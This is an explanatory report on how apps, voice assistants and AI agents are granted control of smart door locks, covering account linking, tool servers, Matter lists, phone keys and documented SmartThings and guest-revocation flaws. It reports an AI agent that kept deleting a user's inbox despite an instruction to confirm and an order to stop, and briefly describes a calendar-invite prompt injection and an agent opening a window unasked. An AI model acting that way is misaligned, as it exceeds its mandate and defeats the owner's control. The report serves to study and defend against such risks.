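# Prompt-Based Access Control and the Risk of Letting Software Open Doors

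## What it takes for software to open a door

Prompt-based access control is the use of prompts to decide what a piece of software may do. A prompt can be a message that lets a person allow or refuse something, such as an app's request to use a phone's camera. It can also be text given to an AI model to govern its behaviour, in which case the access rules are sentences in that text. Access control in general is much broader. RAND's *Access Controls*, a short guide from the American research institute, covers any measure that restricts systems, data or physical spaces to those entitled to use them.

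Access to buildings used to depend on keys and porters. Phone apps, voice assistants and AI agents (AI models that can act through connected tools) now operate door locks, garage doors, windows, boilers and the entrances of apartment buildings. An error in the software's permissions can therefore let strangers into a house.

### One command, from the kitchen to the bolt

Suppose a homeowner says "unlock the front door" to a smart speaker in the kitchen. The assistant company's software turns the sound into a command. To do so, the company has to trust that the person speaking is allowed to give orders in this house, and its only evidence is the voice and the account the owner used to set up the device.

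The command then goes to the lock maker's server. Google's *Intents* describes the command in Google's system as a short message that names a device and an action. For locks, Google's *Smart Home LockUnlock Trait Schema* requires only one field, "lock", which is set to true to lock and false to unlock. Google attaches an access token to every such message. A token is a digital credential that lets whoever holds it use a service within set limits, and Google has this one because the owner previously linked their account with the lock maker to their Google account.

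Amazon's Alexa works in much the same way. Amazon defines an access token as a credential that identifies the customer and represents the customer's permission. The sample lock command in Amazon's documentation contains a token and an identifier for the device, but no field for who spoke. The lock maker's server can check the token, and Amazon's *Validate and Use Access Tokens in Smart Home, Video, and Meetings Skill* tells developers to do so because the customer may have closed the account or the token may have expired. But a valid token only shows which account an order belongs to. The server has to rely on the assistant company for everything that happened before the order arrived, including whether the software heard the words correctly.

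Unlocking usually takes an extra step. Google's *Secondary User Verification* requires lock makers to demand a PIN before a door unlocks if they want Google to certify their product's connection. The lock maker's server answers the first request with an error that means "challenge needed", and the assistant asks the speaker for a security code. Google then resends the command with the digits attached, and the lock maker's server, not Google, decides whether they are correct. If they are, the server reports success. If not, the assistant asks again, and after too many failures the server can end the exchange and send the person to the lock's own app. A correct PIN shows that the speaker knows it, which is good evidence of authorization only while the owner keeps it private.

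Amazon's Alexa cannot unlock a door until someone enables the feature for that lock in the Alexa app. The Google exchange may be unavailable to some customers. The lock maker Nuki says on a help page that Google Home does not currently support locking or unlocking its locks by voice, and attributes this to the switch to Google's Gemini model and a limitation around the PIN.

The lock maker's server still has to reach the lock. Nuki says some of its locks connect directly to the home Wi-Fi, while others have only short-range Bluetooth and need a bridge, a small box in the house that relays messages between the server and the lock. The bridge cannot decrypt the commands it forwards. A household may also run a home hub, a device or program that controls products from many makers. Home Assistant's *Nuki Bridge*, a manual page for one such hub program, has the owner set up a separate access token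 of 6 to 20 characters for the hub to use. The bridge then accepts commands from anything that holds that token.

How much the lock relies on the server depends on where the command starts. Nuki's phone app encrypts its commands for the lock, and according to Nuki the server can only pass them on. Each unlock command must also include a random number that the lock accepts only once, so Nuki's locks reject recorded copies. A malicious server on this route could lose or delay a command but should not be able to invent one. A command from a voice assistant, however, reaches the lock maker's server as a readable message from Google or Amazon, and part of the lock maker's system has to convert it into a command the lock accepts. The lock relies on that part of the system to have checked the token and the PIN.

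Finally, a motor turns the bolt. The result can still be uncertain, because Google's format includes a "jammed" state that doesn't indicate whether the door is locked. A report of success also covers only the bolt. Nuki makes a separate sensor to detect whether the door is open.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

This chain involves two checks that are easy to confuse, authentication and authorization. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) defined both for shared computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, and the definitions fit a front door reasonably well. Authenticating means verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorizing means granting someone access to a particular thing. A cleaner who arrives on the wrong day may prove who she is and still have no right to come in. If a burglar uses a PIN he overheard from the owner, the permissions are correct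 but the wrong person is using them.

Delegated authority is the power a device's owner gives an app, an assistant or another person to operate it. Saltzer and Schroeder called passing on this power "propagation" and taking it back "revoking". People also delegate without software when they leave a key with a neighbour, but that key goes to a particular person. By contrast, Google's *Account Linking* expects the lock maker to let several Google users connect to the same account, so the "customer" in the lock maker's records may be a whole family.

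Every grant of this kind has a scope, the set of devices and actions it covers. Under the 1975 paper's principle of least privilege, each program and each user should have only the authority that the job requires. An app that turns on the hall light does not need access to the lock. Restricting its scope limits the damage when the app goes wrong and shortens the list of programs to inspect if a door is found to have been open all night. It does not make the app any less malicious or buggy.

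Least privilege gets harder when one program works for several people. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, at a company that sold time on its machines. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had a special licence to write in its own system directory, because it kept statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When one user named the billing file as the place for his debugging output, the operating system checked the compiler's licence and allowed the write, which destroyed the billing information.

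The user had no right to access that file, but the compiler did and used its right on his behalf. Hardy attributed this to "authority stemming from two sources", the user and the compiler itself, which the program could not keep apart. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that ends up using it for someone who lacks it.

A voice assistant with the owner's token is in the same position as the compiler. If a visitor says "unlock the front door", the message that leaves the house contains the same token as if the owner had said it. In Hardy's account, the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler the extra licence. An assistant that takes orders from anyone in the room is likewise fine while it only plays music, but becomes a problem when the owner connects the lock, even if its code stays the same.

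Hardy did not think much of patching the compiler to refuse the name of the billing file, because there were other sensitive files in the same directory and some users might have good reason to write there. His remedy was the capability, a credential that both identifies a thing and permits its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use only that capability to write. At the door, the cleaner's request would come with the cleaner's own credential, and the assistant could not substitute the owner's. This is attractive for phones, which can store credentials, but it helps less with speech, because a spoken request carries no credential.

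### The two kinds of prompt at the door

A permission prompt is a message that asks a person to allow or refuse an app's access or action. For example, the owner's phone shows "The assistant wants to unlock the front door. Allow?" and the door stays locked until the owner taps yes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested having a person approve each action against two alternatives.

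Model instructions, also called the system prompt, are the text that a developer or owner gives an AI model to govern its behaviour. A prompt rule is an access rule that exists only as a sentence in that text. For example, a home assistant's instructions might include "Unlock the front door for the cleaner only on Tuesdays." The door then stays locked to the cleaner on Wednesday only if the model complies. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) uses "prompt-based access control" in this sense. In Uppala's tests, such rules reduced the number of forbidden actions but never eliminated them.

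Permission prompts and prompt rules can fail for different reasons. A person answering a permission prompt may be busy or may tap yes out of habit. A prompt rule depends on the model applying it correctly each time, along with everything else in front of it. People also combine the two without noticing. Yan recounts how a safety researcher wanted permission prompts but had only a prompt rule asking for them, an instruction to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

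Google's PIN procedure is a third type, the external check, in which ordinary program code outside the model allows or blocks each action by fixed rules. The lock maker's server refuses an unlock command without the correct PIN, however persuasive the request to the model was. This protection is much weaker if the owner has saved the PIN somewhere the assistant can read it.

### A door compared with a file

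Most of these ideas come from computers that stored files, and a door strains them in a few places.

The first is time, because a mistake with a door is usually harder to undo than a mistake with a file. The owner of a file that a program changed by mistake can often restore an earlier copy, but relocking a door does not remove anyone who has already come in. Some mistakes with files can't be undone either. Hardy's company lost its billing information, and a thief who has read a document still knows what it says. Still, a record that shows the mistake an hour later is much less useful for a door than for most files. Some errors also last longer than one opening. *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)* (He, Golla and colleagues, 2018) compares a babysitter who unlocks the door from inside with one who sets a standing rule to unlock it whenever anybody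 rings the bell. Both use the same lock, but the rule keeps letting strangers in.

A phone normally has one user, who accepts its risks, but a front door protects everyone in the building, and most of them never agreed to the risks of letting software open it. He et al. point out that home devices took their methods of checking users from phones and desktop computers, which are shared less often, and that the person misusing a lock may be someone who is legitimately in the home, such as a child or a temporary worker. In their survey of 425 people, the permissions participants wanted to grant differed sharply between functions of a single device and between the people requesting access, so a list of which devices each person may use cannot express them.

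A door that stays shut can also be dangerous. The usual advice in computer security is to refuse access when in doubt, and the 1975 paper argues that a mistaken refusal is safe because somebody will soon notice and correct it. That is reasonable for a file, but even a short delay can harm a resident locked out on a freezing night, or someone who has collapsed in a flat while a paramedic waits outside. Nuki's locks have a physical button that works without any Bluetooth message, which helps people inside who can reach it but not the paramedic. The designer of a lock therefore cannot resolve every doubtful case by keeping the door locked, and an attacker can try to fake the conditions for any emergency exception.

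### An example household

The rest of this discussion uses one imaginary household as an example. The owner lives in the house and holds the account with the lock maker. A lodger rents a room, comes and goes at all hours, and had no say in the choice of lock. A cleaner comes on Tuesdays and needs to get through the front door, but does not need to control anything else.

The owner also has an assistant, an AI agent that reads the owner's calendar and can operate the front-door lock, a motorised window and the boiler. It operates them through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a tool with stated arguments, such as the unlocking tool with the argument "front door". Each call uses the owner's access tokens. The agent may also act when nobody has spoken. A calendar entry that reads "plumber, 10 am" could be enough for it to unlock the door at ten.

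Google's rules would require a PIN for the lock and the window. They don't require one for heating, although they do require a yes-or-no confirmation for air conditioners in Japan. Lock and boiler makers may add their own checks, but by default the boiler is the easiest of the three devices to access. Switching it off for a week in January could burst the pipes or make a frail person ill.

Things can go wrong in this house without anyone breaking a lock. The cleaner might ask to be let in on a Wednesday, and the assistant might use the owner's authority to open the door. A stranger might send the owner a calendar invitation with hidden instructions to the assistant, which is an indirect prompt injection. Even without an attacker, the owner might ask the assistant to keep the house cool and go out, and the assistant might open the ground-floor window. That is overreach, an agent's action that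 goes beyond what its user asked for. The owner might not object to the open window until the lodger comes home and finds the laptop missing.

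## How an app or assistant is granted control of a lock

The assistant in the example household can unlock the front door because it has the owner's access token. The owner has probably never seen that token, because two companies' servers exchanged it after the owner tapped a button labeled something like "Agree and link".

### Linking two accounts

Most lock makers connect to an assistant through OAuth, an open standard that lets one service act on a person's account at another service without learning the password. Google's *Implement an OAuth 2.0 server* describes the exchange step by step.

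The owner picks the lock maker from a list in the Google Home app, and Google opens the lock maker's sign-in page in a browser. The page's web address includes an identifier for Google and a return address for the browser, and the lock maker has to check both. If it didn't check the return address, an attacker could write a link that takes the owner through the genuine sign-in page and then sends the result to the attacker.

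After signing in, the owner sees a consent screen. Google requires it to include a statement such as "By signing in, you are authorizing Google to control your devices." The screen must also make clear that the account will be linked to Google as a whole, not to one product such as Google Home. Google recommends, but does not require, that the screen explain what data Google needs and offer a way to cancel. *Integrating with Google Home*, a help page from the lock maker August, describes a process in which the owner agrees to let Google operate their August locks and view their status, and then chooses a PIN. The wording covers locks in general, so an owner with locks on the front door and the shed appears to give Google access to both.

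The lock maker then creates an authorization code, which typically expires after about ten minutes, and the browser passes it back to Google. Google's server sends the code directly to the lock maker's server, along with a secret that the two companies arranged in advance. A thief who copied the code from the browser couldn't use it without that secret. If the code and secret are both valid, the lock maker's server returns two tokens.

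When an owner links their lock account to their Google account, Google receives an access token, which typically lasts an hour, and a refresh token, which does not expire and which Google uses to get new access tokens. Google also receives a list of the owner's devices and may request the owner's name and email address. The owner sees only that the accounts are now linked.

Google's request has an optional field for the scope. If a lock maker defines no scopes, the token lets Google do whatever the lock maker's server allows with that account. The owner can't limit the grant to Tuesdays, or to locking without unlocking, unless the lock maker has built that option.

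Renewal doesn't involve the owner, so the one-hour limit on an access token reduces the damage if the token is stolen but doesn't shorten the grant, which can continue for years after the owner has forgotten it. According to release notes from Google (2026), the Home app began in April 2026 to show a prompt when a device is offline because its link has expired, letting the owner restore the link with a single tap. This is convenient, but it presents an expired permission as a fault to repair, when the prompt could instead ask whether the owner still wants the link.

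To revoke the grant, the owner unlinks the accounts. Google recommends that lock makers let users do this in the lock maker's own settings, and asks lock makers to tell Google when a user unlinks there. Once the lock maker cancels the refresh token, Google can't obtain new access tokens. An access token issued a few minutes earlier may keep working for the rest of its hour unless the lock maker's server cancels it too.

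### Permission for one lock out of three

Account linking lets Google control the lock maker's devices. Google's Home APIs, a set of programming interfaces, do the reverse by letting other companies' apps control devices that the owner has already connected to Google Home. The owner's consent is considerably more fine-grained with the Home APIs than with account linking.

In Google's *Permissions API*, the owner picks a Google account, then a home, and then sees a list of device types. For a published app, the list contains only the types Google has approved for that app. The owner can choose sensitive devices one by one, and Google gives the example of a person with three locks who gives an app access to only one. The app can't read, control or automate any device the owner left out. An app still in testing gets access to every supported device in the home, but only people the developer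 has registered as testers, up to 100, can grant that access.

The owner can revoke the permission in two main ways. Removing the app on the Google account page cancels its token on every phone and in every home. The Linked Apps page, in the Home app or on the web, lets the owner remove access entirely or narrow it, for example by removing the lock and leaving the lights. After an owner removes access in the Home app, the linked app's permission check can still return "granted" while the list of homes comes back empty. Google tells developers to treat that combination as a revocation.

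An app needs broader access to schedule a free-form command than a specific one. It can create an automation that gives Google's assistant a sentence to carry out at a set time, such as "play some music" at ten in the evening. Because the sentence could refer to almost anything, the app must have access to all of the user's devices except cameras to create the automation. When the automation runs, the app needs access only to the devices that the command affects. This precaution is sensible, but it conflicts with least privilege, because an app that only schedules music this way must also have access to the lock.

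Google's own assistant gets broader access than a third-party app. Google says that when an owner connects the Gemini phone app to Google Home, Gemini may control the same homes and devices as the owner's account, including any that the owner adds later or that someone else shares with them. An owner who connected Gemini to control the lights and added a motorised blind a year later would not have to approve access to the blind.

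### Exposed devices and a token for everything

Home Assistant, the hub program that can control a Nuki bridge, can give an AI model access in two very different ways. The first is its Assist interface. The model can act only on the "entities" (devices, or single functions of a device) that the owner exposes, and only through a fixed set of request types. If the owner doesn't expose the front door, the model can't unlock it this way.

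The second is an access token for the REST API, a general programming interface that lets a program manage devices, automations and connections to other services. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, chose the token for their experiments because they wanted agents that could repair a failed automation or respond to a power cut, and Assist excludes all administrative tasks. They gave the agent a temporary token that simulated a privileged user's access and that an authorized user could revoke from the settings page. They wrote each of the agent's tools by hand and left out any that would reach the operating system or the network configuration.

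When the researchers asked the agent for information from the restricted areas, it tried the tools it had and failed. This is mildly encouraging, but the trial used dummy devices and some real ones, such as a smart light, with no critical devices, and the paper reports no determined attack. The agent was also limited more by its list of tools than by its token. If one tool had let it send any request to the REST API, it could have used the token to do anything a privileged user can do there.

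Home Assistant also lets an owner give people much narrower access. In Android Authority's *Google Home is missing the one feature every smart home needs* (2026), Dhruv Bhutani describes HAPass, an add-on that creates a web link to chosen devices that expires at a set time. Bhutani suggests a three-hour link for a repair technician that includes the front-door lock. This would suit the cleaner too, although the owner would have to send a new link every week. The guest conveniently needs no account, but anyone who gets hold of the link before it expires can use it.

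### How a device function becomes a tool

An AI model produces text, so it needs other software to turn some of that text into a command for the lock. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in 2024, is a common format for connecting models to such software. A small program called an MCP server sits between the model and the lock.

For the example household, a programmer would start with an ordinary function that sends an unlock command to the lock maker along with the owner's token. The MCP server offers this function as a tool, with a name such as "unlock_door", a description in plain English, and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts (here, only the name of the door). The assistant's software fetches the list of tools and adds it to the model's input.

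If the owner then asks the assistant to let the plumber in, the model writes a call to the tool "unlock_door" with the argument "front door". The assistant's software passes the call to the MCP server, which runs the function and returns a line of text such as "front door unlocked". The model uses that line to write its reply to the owner.

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez did something similar by hand. For each tool, they gave the model a short note with the tool's name, number of parameters and expected output. These descriptions influence when a model uses a tool, so a vague one can cause mistakes even if the tool's code is correct.

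This arrangement can keep the token inside the MCP server, so the model never has to read it and can't reveal it to a stranger. However, the server will use the token for any well-formed call, which puts it in the same position as Hardy's compiler. A schema can reject a call for a door that doesn't exist, but a call at three in the morning will go through unless the programmer writes a rule about hours into the function. The protocol's documentation recommends that a person be able to refuse tool calls, but the assistant's software determines whether the owner can.

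The programmer also decides how much the agent can control, often without thinking of it as a security decision. A tool that can only unlock the front door gives the agent little access. A general "control_device" tool is less work to write, but it also gives the agent control of the window and the boiler.

### A list kept on the lock

Matter is a standard that lets smart-home devices work with other companies' systems over the home network. A Matter lock stores its own access control list and checks every command against it, so the check works even if the lock maker's server is down.

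When the owner adds the lock to a system such as Google's, the setup process installs cryptographic certificates on the lock and the hub so they can recognise each other. It also adds entries to the lock's access control list. Each entry names one or more controllers (such as a hub or phone), the parts of the lock they may use, and a privilege level. The main levels are view, operate, manage and administer. Unlocking needs at least "operate", and only an administrator may change the list. If no entry allows a command, the lock refuses it.

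In principle, this allows carefully limited permissions. A heating controller could be allowed to see whether the door is locked, so that it can turn the boiler down when everyone has left, but not to unlock it. In practice, the setup software writes the permission entries, and few owners will ever look at them.

The list is good at keeping out unknown software, but a bigger limitation is that its entries identify controllers, not people. If the owner, the lodger and the AI agent all send commands through the same hub, the lock receives them from one controller with one set of rights, and the list can't distinguish who sent them. A Matter lock can also require a PIN with each remote unlock command and check the PIN itself.

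### The phone as a key

With a phone key, the phone proves to the lock that it holds a particular cryptographic key, so no assistant or lock maker's server has to confirm that someone is allowed in when the door opens. Apple's *Access your car, home, workplace, and hotel room with keys in Wallet* describes one version, a home key in the Wallet app that opens some locks compatible with HomeKit, Apple's smart-home system.

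Aliro is a standard meant to let locks work with any smartphone or wearable without a dedicated app, according to MacRumors' *Apple-Supported Aliro 1.0 Smart Lock Standard Officially Released* (2026). Its first version came out on 26 February 2026. In *Introducing Aliro 1.0* (2026), the Connectivity Standards Alliance, the industry group that also runs Matter, lists Apple, Google and Samsung among the standard's supporters.

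Aliro uses asymmetric cryptography, which relies on two mathematically related keys. The phone keeps the private key secret, and the lock needs only the public one. In outline, the lock sends the phone a new random value, the phone signs it with the private key, and the lock checks the signature with the public key. Because the value is new each time, replaying a recorded exchange won't open the lock, as is also the case with Nuki's own app.

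The phone and lock can do this by near-field communication (NFC), when the user taps the phone on the lock, or by Bluetooth, which the user can start from further away. A third option adds ultra-wideband (UWB), a radio technique that measures distance, so that the door can unlock as the owner walks up. None of this needs the internet, and the Alliance says it should work in places such as underground garages and lifts.

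The standard is now in use, though with few products so far. Android Authority's *Samsung just turned your Galaxy phone into a digital house key* reports that Samsung announced a home key built on Aliro earlier in 2026. In May, the lock brand ULTRALOQ (2026) announced that several of its locks had passed certification. Google followed on 11 November. *Google Wallet adds digital home keys to open your front door* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that the feature went first to users of a public preview, with three compatible products from Aqara, Schlage and Nuki, and that only the Aqara lock supported hands-free unlocking at launch. Google has since announced the feature for Android users generally.

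Google's version is convenient but grants broad access, because the key belongs to the home rather than to a single lock and opens every compatible lock there. It also works while the phone's screen is locked, provided that somebody unlocked the phone within the past few hours. Oberoi presents that time limit as protection against theft. It stops a thief who tries the door the next day without the passcode, but not one who knows the address and goes straight to the house after taking the phone. The owner can prevent this by requiring a fingerprint or screen lock for every tap. Google leaves unlocking on approach off by default, so that people don't unlock their front door by accident when they walk past it.

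Phone keys are currently less useful for the cleaner. The Alliance says it may add secure key sharing in later versions, but until then an owner depends on what each wallet or lock maker provides. ULTRALOQ says property managers can issue and revoke keys centrally, but this is the company's description of its own product.

A phone key is much harder for an AI agent in a data centre to misuse, because the agent can't hold a phone up to the door. But Google's home key requires a lock that also supports Matter, and many such locks accept commands from the maker's app and server too. Adding a phone key without removing those older connections only increases the number of ways to open the door.

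### Which assistants will unlock a door

Google uses the Gemini name for two assistants. One of them, the Gemini app on a phone, does not unlock doors. Google says the app can't complete any action on a security device that requires a PIN, and instead opens the Google Home app or offers a link to it. Google also warns that these home controls are for convenience, not for safety-critical uses.

Gemini for Home, which replaces Google Assistant on speakers and displays, started reaching homes in the United States in October 2025. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* says that switching applies to everyone in the home and can't be reversed, so the owner can switch the lodger too. The page lists smart home controls among the free features but doesn't mention door locks. As noted earlier, Nuki says voice control of its locks stopped working with the move to Gemini, whereas Yale's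 *Integrating with Google Home* tells customers that they can ask Google to unlock the door and then say their PIN. Yale may be describing homes that still have the older assistant, or the two companies' connections may differ. Either way, an owner should not count on unlocking by voice through a Google speaker.

When unlocking by voice was new on Amazon's Alexa, Consumer Reports explained that the owner had to re-enter their Amazon email address and password and set a PIN to enable it. It also said that Alexa required the PIN every time and disabled the feature after three wrong attempts. Instructions from the lock maker Solity (2026) still include a four-digit PIN for voice, and they list separate switches for unlocking in the app and by voice. Some companies ask for further consent. According to *Alarm.com Skill Enable secure commands*, a help page for customers of the security company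 Alarm.com, the owner decides during account linking whether Alexa may use "secure commands", which unlock a door, open a garage or disarm an alarm.

It is less clear how much of this applies to Alexa+, Amazon's newer assistant based on generative AI. These settings belong to the Alexa app, and the PIN probably remains, since removing it would make locks much less secure. But according to Amazon's *Set Up Lock Screen Security with Alexa*, Alexa+ lacks an older setting that blocks responses about smart-home devices on Alexa earbuds and glasses while the phone is locked.

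For years, Siri has required people to unlock their iPhone before it will unlock a door, so the request depends on the phone's passcode or face recognition instead of a spoken code. Apple could change this in any new version of Siri, so an owner who relies on it should check by trying the command with the phone locked.

The routes differ most in where the credential is and what happens when the internet connection fails:

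| Route | Who holds the credential | How fine the scope is | How the owner revokes it | Works without the internet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth account linking | The assistant company's servers | Whatever the lock maker offers, possibly the whole account | Unlink the accounts | No |
| Google Home APIs | The app, through the owner's Google account | One home, device types, single locks | Google account page or Linked Apps page | Consent needs it; control depends on the device and hub |
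| Home Assistant, exposed entities | The hub program in the house | Chosen devices or functions | Stop exposing the entity | Yes, if the lock and the AI model both run locally |
| Home Assistant, access token | Any program that has the token | Everything the token's user may do, unless the program's tools limit it | Delete the token in the settings | Yes, within the home network |
| MCP server | The server program | Whatever its tools allow | Remove the tool or cancel the server's token | Only if the model, server and lock are all local |
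| Matter access list | The hub or other controller | Single functions of a device, but no distinction between people who share a hub | Remove the controller from the lock's list | Yes, for local commands |
| Phone key (Apple home key, Aliro) | The phone or watch | With Google Wallet, all compatible locks in one home | Remove the key from the lock or wallet | Yes, at the door |

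## Grants that are too broad, too long or shared by the wrong people

An app can do exactly what its owner installed it to do and still have enough authority to let a burglar in. Some of the clearest evidence comes from Samsung's smart-home platform, SmartThings, as it worked in 2015. Outside developers wrote small apps that ran on the company's servers and controlled devices through a hub in the house.

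### What SmartThings apps could do and didn't need to

For *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications*, Fernandes, Jung and Prakash (2016) downloaded the source code of 499 of the 521 apps available in July 2015. They also downloaded 132 device handlers, the programs that translated between apps and particular kinds of device.

SmartThings divided authority into 64 "capabilities", each a set of commands that an app could send and readings that it could see. (These are different from Hardy's capabilities, described earlier.) The lock capability, for example, contained the commands to lock and unlock and the current state of the lock. To measure overprivilege, meaning authority that an app holds but doesn't use, the researchers needed to know everything each capability allowed. The official documentation listed 66 commands, but the researchers found 93 by querying SmartThings' own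 servers.

They then wrote a program that went through each app's code, listed the commands and readings the app used, and compared them with what the app was entitled to. They examined doubtful cases by hand and put the program's false positive rate at 4.8%.

At least 276 of the apps (55%) requested capabilities that gave them authority they never used. Often the developer had no narrower option. An app that locked the door automatically needed only the "lock" command, but it had to request the whole lock capability, which also let it unlock the door. Fernandes and colleagues considered wrongful locking an inconvenience and thought wrongful unlocking could lead to a burglary. That understates the danger of a door that won't open, but they were right that an app that needs only one of the commands shouldn't have to request both.

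SmartThings also gave apps capabilities they hadn't requested. When an owner installed an app that asked for the battery capability, the screen listed every device with a battery and didn't mention capabilities. If the owner picked the door lock, the app received everything the lock's handler supported, including unlocking and setting PINs. This gave 213 apps (43%) capabilities they didn't use. The true figure was probably higher, because the researchers didn't know which devices people owned and assumed the handlers with the fewest capabilities.

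An earlier study of 940 Android apps found that about a third were overprivileged, and named developer confusion as one main reason. On SmartThings, even careful developers couldn't avoid the problem, and some had come to depend on it. The researchers found 68 apps that used capabilities they hadn't requested, such as one that played music when a door opened and also switched the speaker on and off. Fixing the platform would have broken those apps.

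The researchers built four attacks to show how unused authority could be exploited. One used a popular Android app for controlling SmartThings devices. The developer had left in the app's code the secret that identified it to SmartThings. With that secret, an attacker could use the return-address trick described earlier to collect a token when the owner signed in. The Android app only let users lock and unlock the door, but its counterpart on SmartThings' servers ran any lock command it received. The researchers sent a command to set a new PIN, and the lock accepted it. A burglar with the token could also have unlocked the door directly, but the PIN would keep working after the developer fixed the app, or if the hub went offline.

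For another attack, the researchers wrote a battery monitor app that requested only the battery capability. Whenever the owner set a new PIN on a Schlage lock, the lock's handler published a message containing the PIN in plain text, which any app with any kind of access to the lock could read. The battery monitor texted the PIN to the attacker. In a survey of 22 SmartThings users, over 70% said they would be interested in a battery monitor and would give it access to a door lock, while only 14% thought it could spy on PINs. The sample is tiny, but the result isn't surprising, since users saw nothing about PINs on the installation screen.

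The remaining two attacks used apps with no capabilities. SmartThings did not check the source of messages about devices or the home, so one app switched off the routine that makes an empty house look occupied, and the other set off a false alarm by faking a detector's signal.

The researchers reported the flaws to SmartThings in December 2015, and they could still read the PINs when they checked again the following spring. Samsung has since replaced the platform and began withdrawing the old apps and handlers in 2022. Newer apps run on their developers' own servers and connect through an interface with OAuth scopes, while new device drivers run on the hub. The 2016 percentages describe a system that no longer exists, but the same mistake is easy to repeat, for instance with the general "control_device" tool mentioned earlier.

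### Why removing a guest may not remove their access

SmartThings apps ran on one company's servers, but a grant can also pass through several companies. *How I Can Unlock Your Smart Door* (Yuan, 2021) gives a typical example. A host links an August lock to Google Home, then uses Google Home to give an Airbnb guest access for the length of the stay. August has granted access to Google, and Google has granted it to the guest, so August may have no record of the guest.

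OAuth covers how Google gets its token from the lock maker, but not how Google should share that access with a guest or how both companies should take it back. Yuan, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Shattered Chain of Trust*, found no standard method for this. Each company had built its own, and the researchers developed a partly automatic tool to check how the methods worked together. According to Yuan, they examined 10 companies' systems, found five serious vulnerabilities and carried out working attacks on all of them.

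One flaw exposed the identifier that SmartThings assigned to each device. Anyone who had the identifier could impersonate the device, so it had to stay private, but Google Home included it in the data it shared with guests. A guest could write it down and, after losing access at the end of the stay, impersonate one of the host's devices to trigger another, such as a lock. Fernandes and colleagues had warned about these identifiers four years earlier, when they found that an app could use one to read a device's messages without permission.

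Another flaw involved IFTTT, a service that lets an event in one product start an action in another. A secret web address for sending commands to IFTTT leaked to people who had only guest access through SmartThings. After the host removed a guest from SmartThings, the guest could still use the address to open a lock connected to IFTTT. With the lighting company Philips Hue, a removed guest could get back in through the interface for linking accounts.

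In each case, the host removed the guest from one company's list. That ends the guest's access only if everything the guest obtained during the stay depends on that list. An identifier or web address that another company accepts by itself will still work after the removal. Luyi Xing, one of the researchers, told Dark Reading in *Security Gaps in IoT Access Control Threaten Devices and Users* that each company designs its method around unstated assumptions. SmartThings assumed that identifiers were private, while Google handled them as ordinary data, though either choice could be reasonable alone.

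The researchers' page of company replies, *Response from SmartThings on Flaw 1 (Device ID disclosure)*, records that SmartThings fixed three flaws and paid $1,000 each for two of them, while Philips Hue confirmed one and promised a fix. These flaws are probably gone, but new ones are likely wherever two companies connect their systems without agreeing on what a removal should cancel.

The problem can also arise within a single device. Many locks and garage controllers accept commands through the maker's app, Apple's HomeKit and a third-party hub, and each route has its own list of users. *Who's In Control?* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) studied 14 popular devices and found all of them vulnerable because access rules set in one route didn't apply in the others.

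Their simplest example is a garage controller made by ismartgate. An owner who manages it only through HomeKit may never set up the maker's own app. The controller then accepts the first person on the home Wi-Fi who sets up that app. A guest with the Wi-Fi password could do this and gain permanent access to open the garage from anywhere, without appearing in the owner's HomeKit list. In the example household, the lodger presumably has the Wi-Fi password too.

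Abode at least tried to coordinate the routes into its security hub, because its app controlled access to HomeKit by issuing a setup code. But a guest with temporary access could read the code and, after the owner removed them, use HomeKit to disarm the alarm. Jia and colleagues proposed having one program on the device control which routes are open. They tested it on a smart light they built, where it worked with both HomeKit and Alexa. All the manufacturers acknowledged the findings.

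Locks that are often offline have a related weakness. As Zhou, Guan and colleagues (2022) explain, locks such as the Kwikset Aura store PINs only on the lock, so that a break-in at the company's servers won't reveal them, while the server manages the list of users. This is sensible, but the lock and the server then have to stay in sync. An owner who removes someone in the app would be wise to check that the person's old code no longer opens the door.

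### Partners, landlords and lodgers

A guest who exploits a leaked identifier needs some technical skill. A former partner may need only the password they have always used.

In 2018 The New York Times reported on domestic-abuse victims whose thermostats, lights and locks seemed to act by themselves. One woman said the code for her front door changed every day and she couldn't work out why. Often one partner had installed the devices, knew all the passwords, and could still control the devices after moving out. In such cases the abuser had a valid account, and the person living in the house often lacked administrator rights.

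Landlords hold a similar position from the start. Tenants in a New York apartment building sued their landlord over a new app-operated lock on the entrance, and won physical keys in a 2019 settlement. The evidence about holiday guests is weaker, because Yuan and Jia and their colleagues showed that guests could keep access to a door but did not report any who had.

Households don't find it easy to say who should have which permission. In their survey, He and colleagues asked each participant about one of 22 functions, such as seeing which lights are on. Participants said whether each of six people (a spouse, a teenage child, a child in elementary school, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbour) should be able to use it always, sometimes or never. Nearly all said a spouse should always be able to use the function, unless it was deleting the logs. They also wanted the others to be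 able to control the lights and thermostat while at home. Many of the other answers depended on the person's age, where they were, or which room the device was in, and almost no product at the time could take these into account.

The researchers suggested that answers with wide agreement could become default settings. Giving spouses full access by default would save most couples some effort, but it is dangerous if they separate, because the access continues until someone remembers to change it. The list of six also leaves out lodgers. An owner may trust a lodger less than a visiting sister, but the lodger lives there and has a much stronger claim to enter the house late at night.

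Products have become more flexible since then. *To Share or Not to Share*, by Alghamdi, Park and colleagues, compared 11 apps and 2 open platforms, including Google Home, Apple Home, August and Home Assistant. The lead author connected each to devices in her own house and used a second phone to act as the guest. Depending on the system, an owner could grant full access, limit it to certain devices, set times, or make it depend on location. Most systems kept detailed logs. Some let the owner remove a guest from just one device, and some let guests remove themselves.

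In 12 of the 13, the guest had to use the owner's app or a web page. The exception was SmartRent, an app for rented housing. It could issue a temporary code to someone who had installed nothing, which is convenient for a cleaner. Alghamdi and colleagues also warned that so many options could confuse people. A comparison of features shows only that a "remove" button exists. Jia and colleagues had already found August locks vulnerable through their other routes, so the button doesn't prove that a removed guest has lost access.

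### Rules for a cleaner and a lodger

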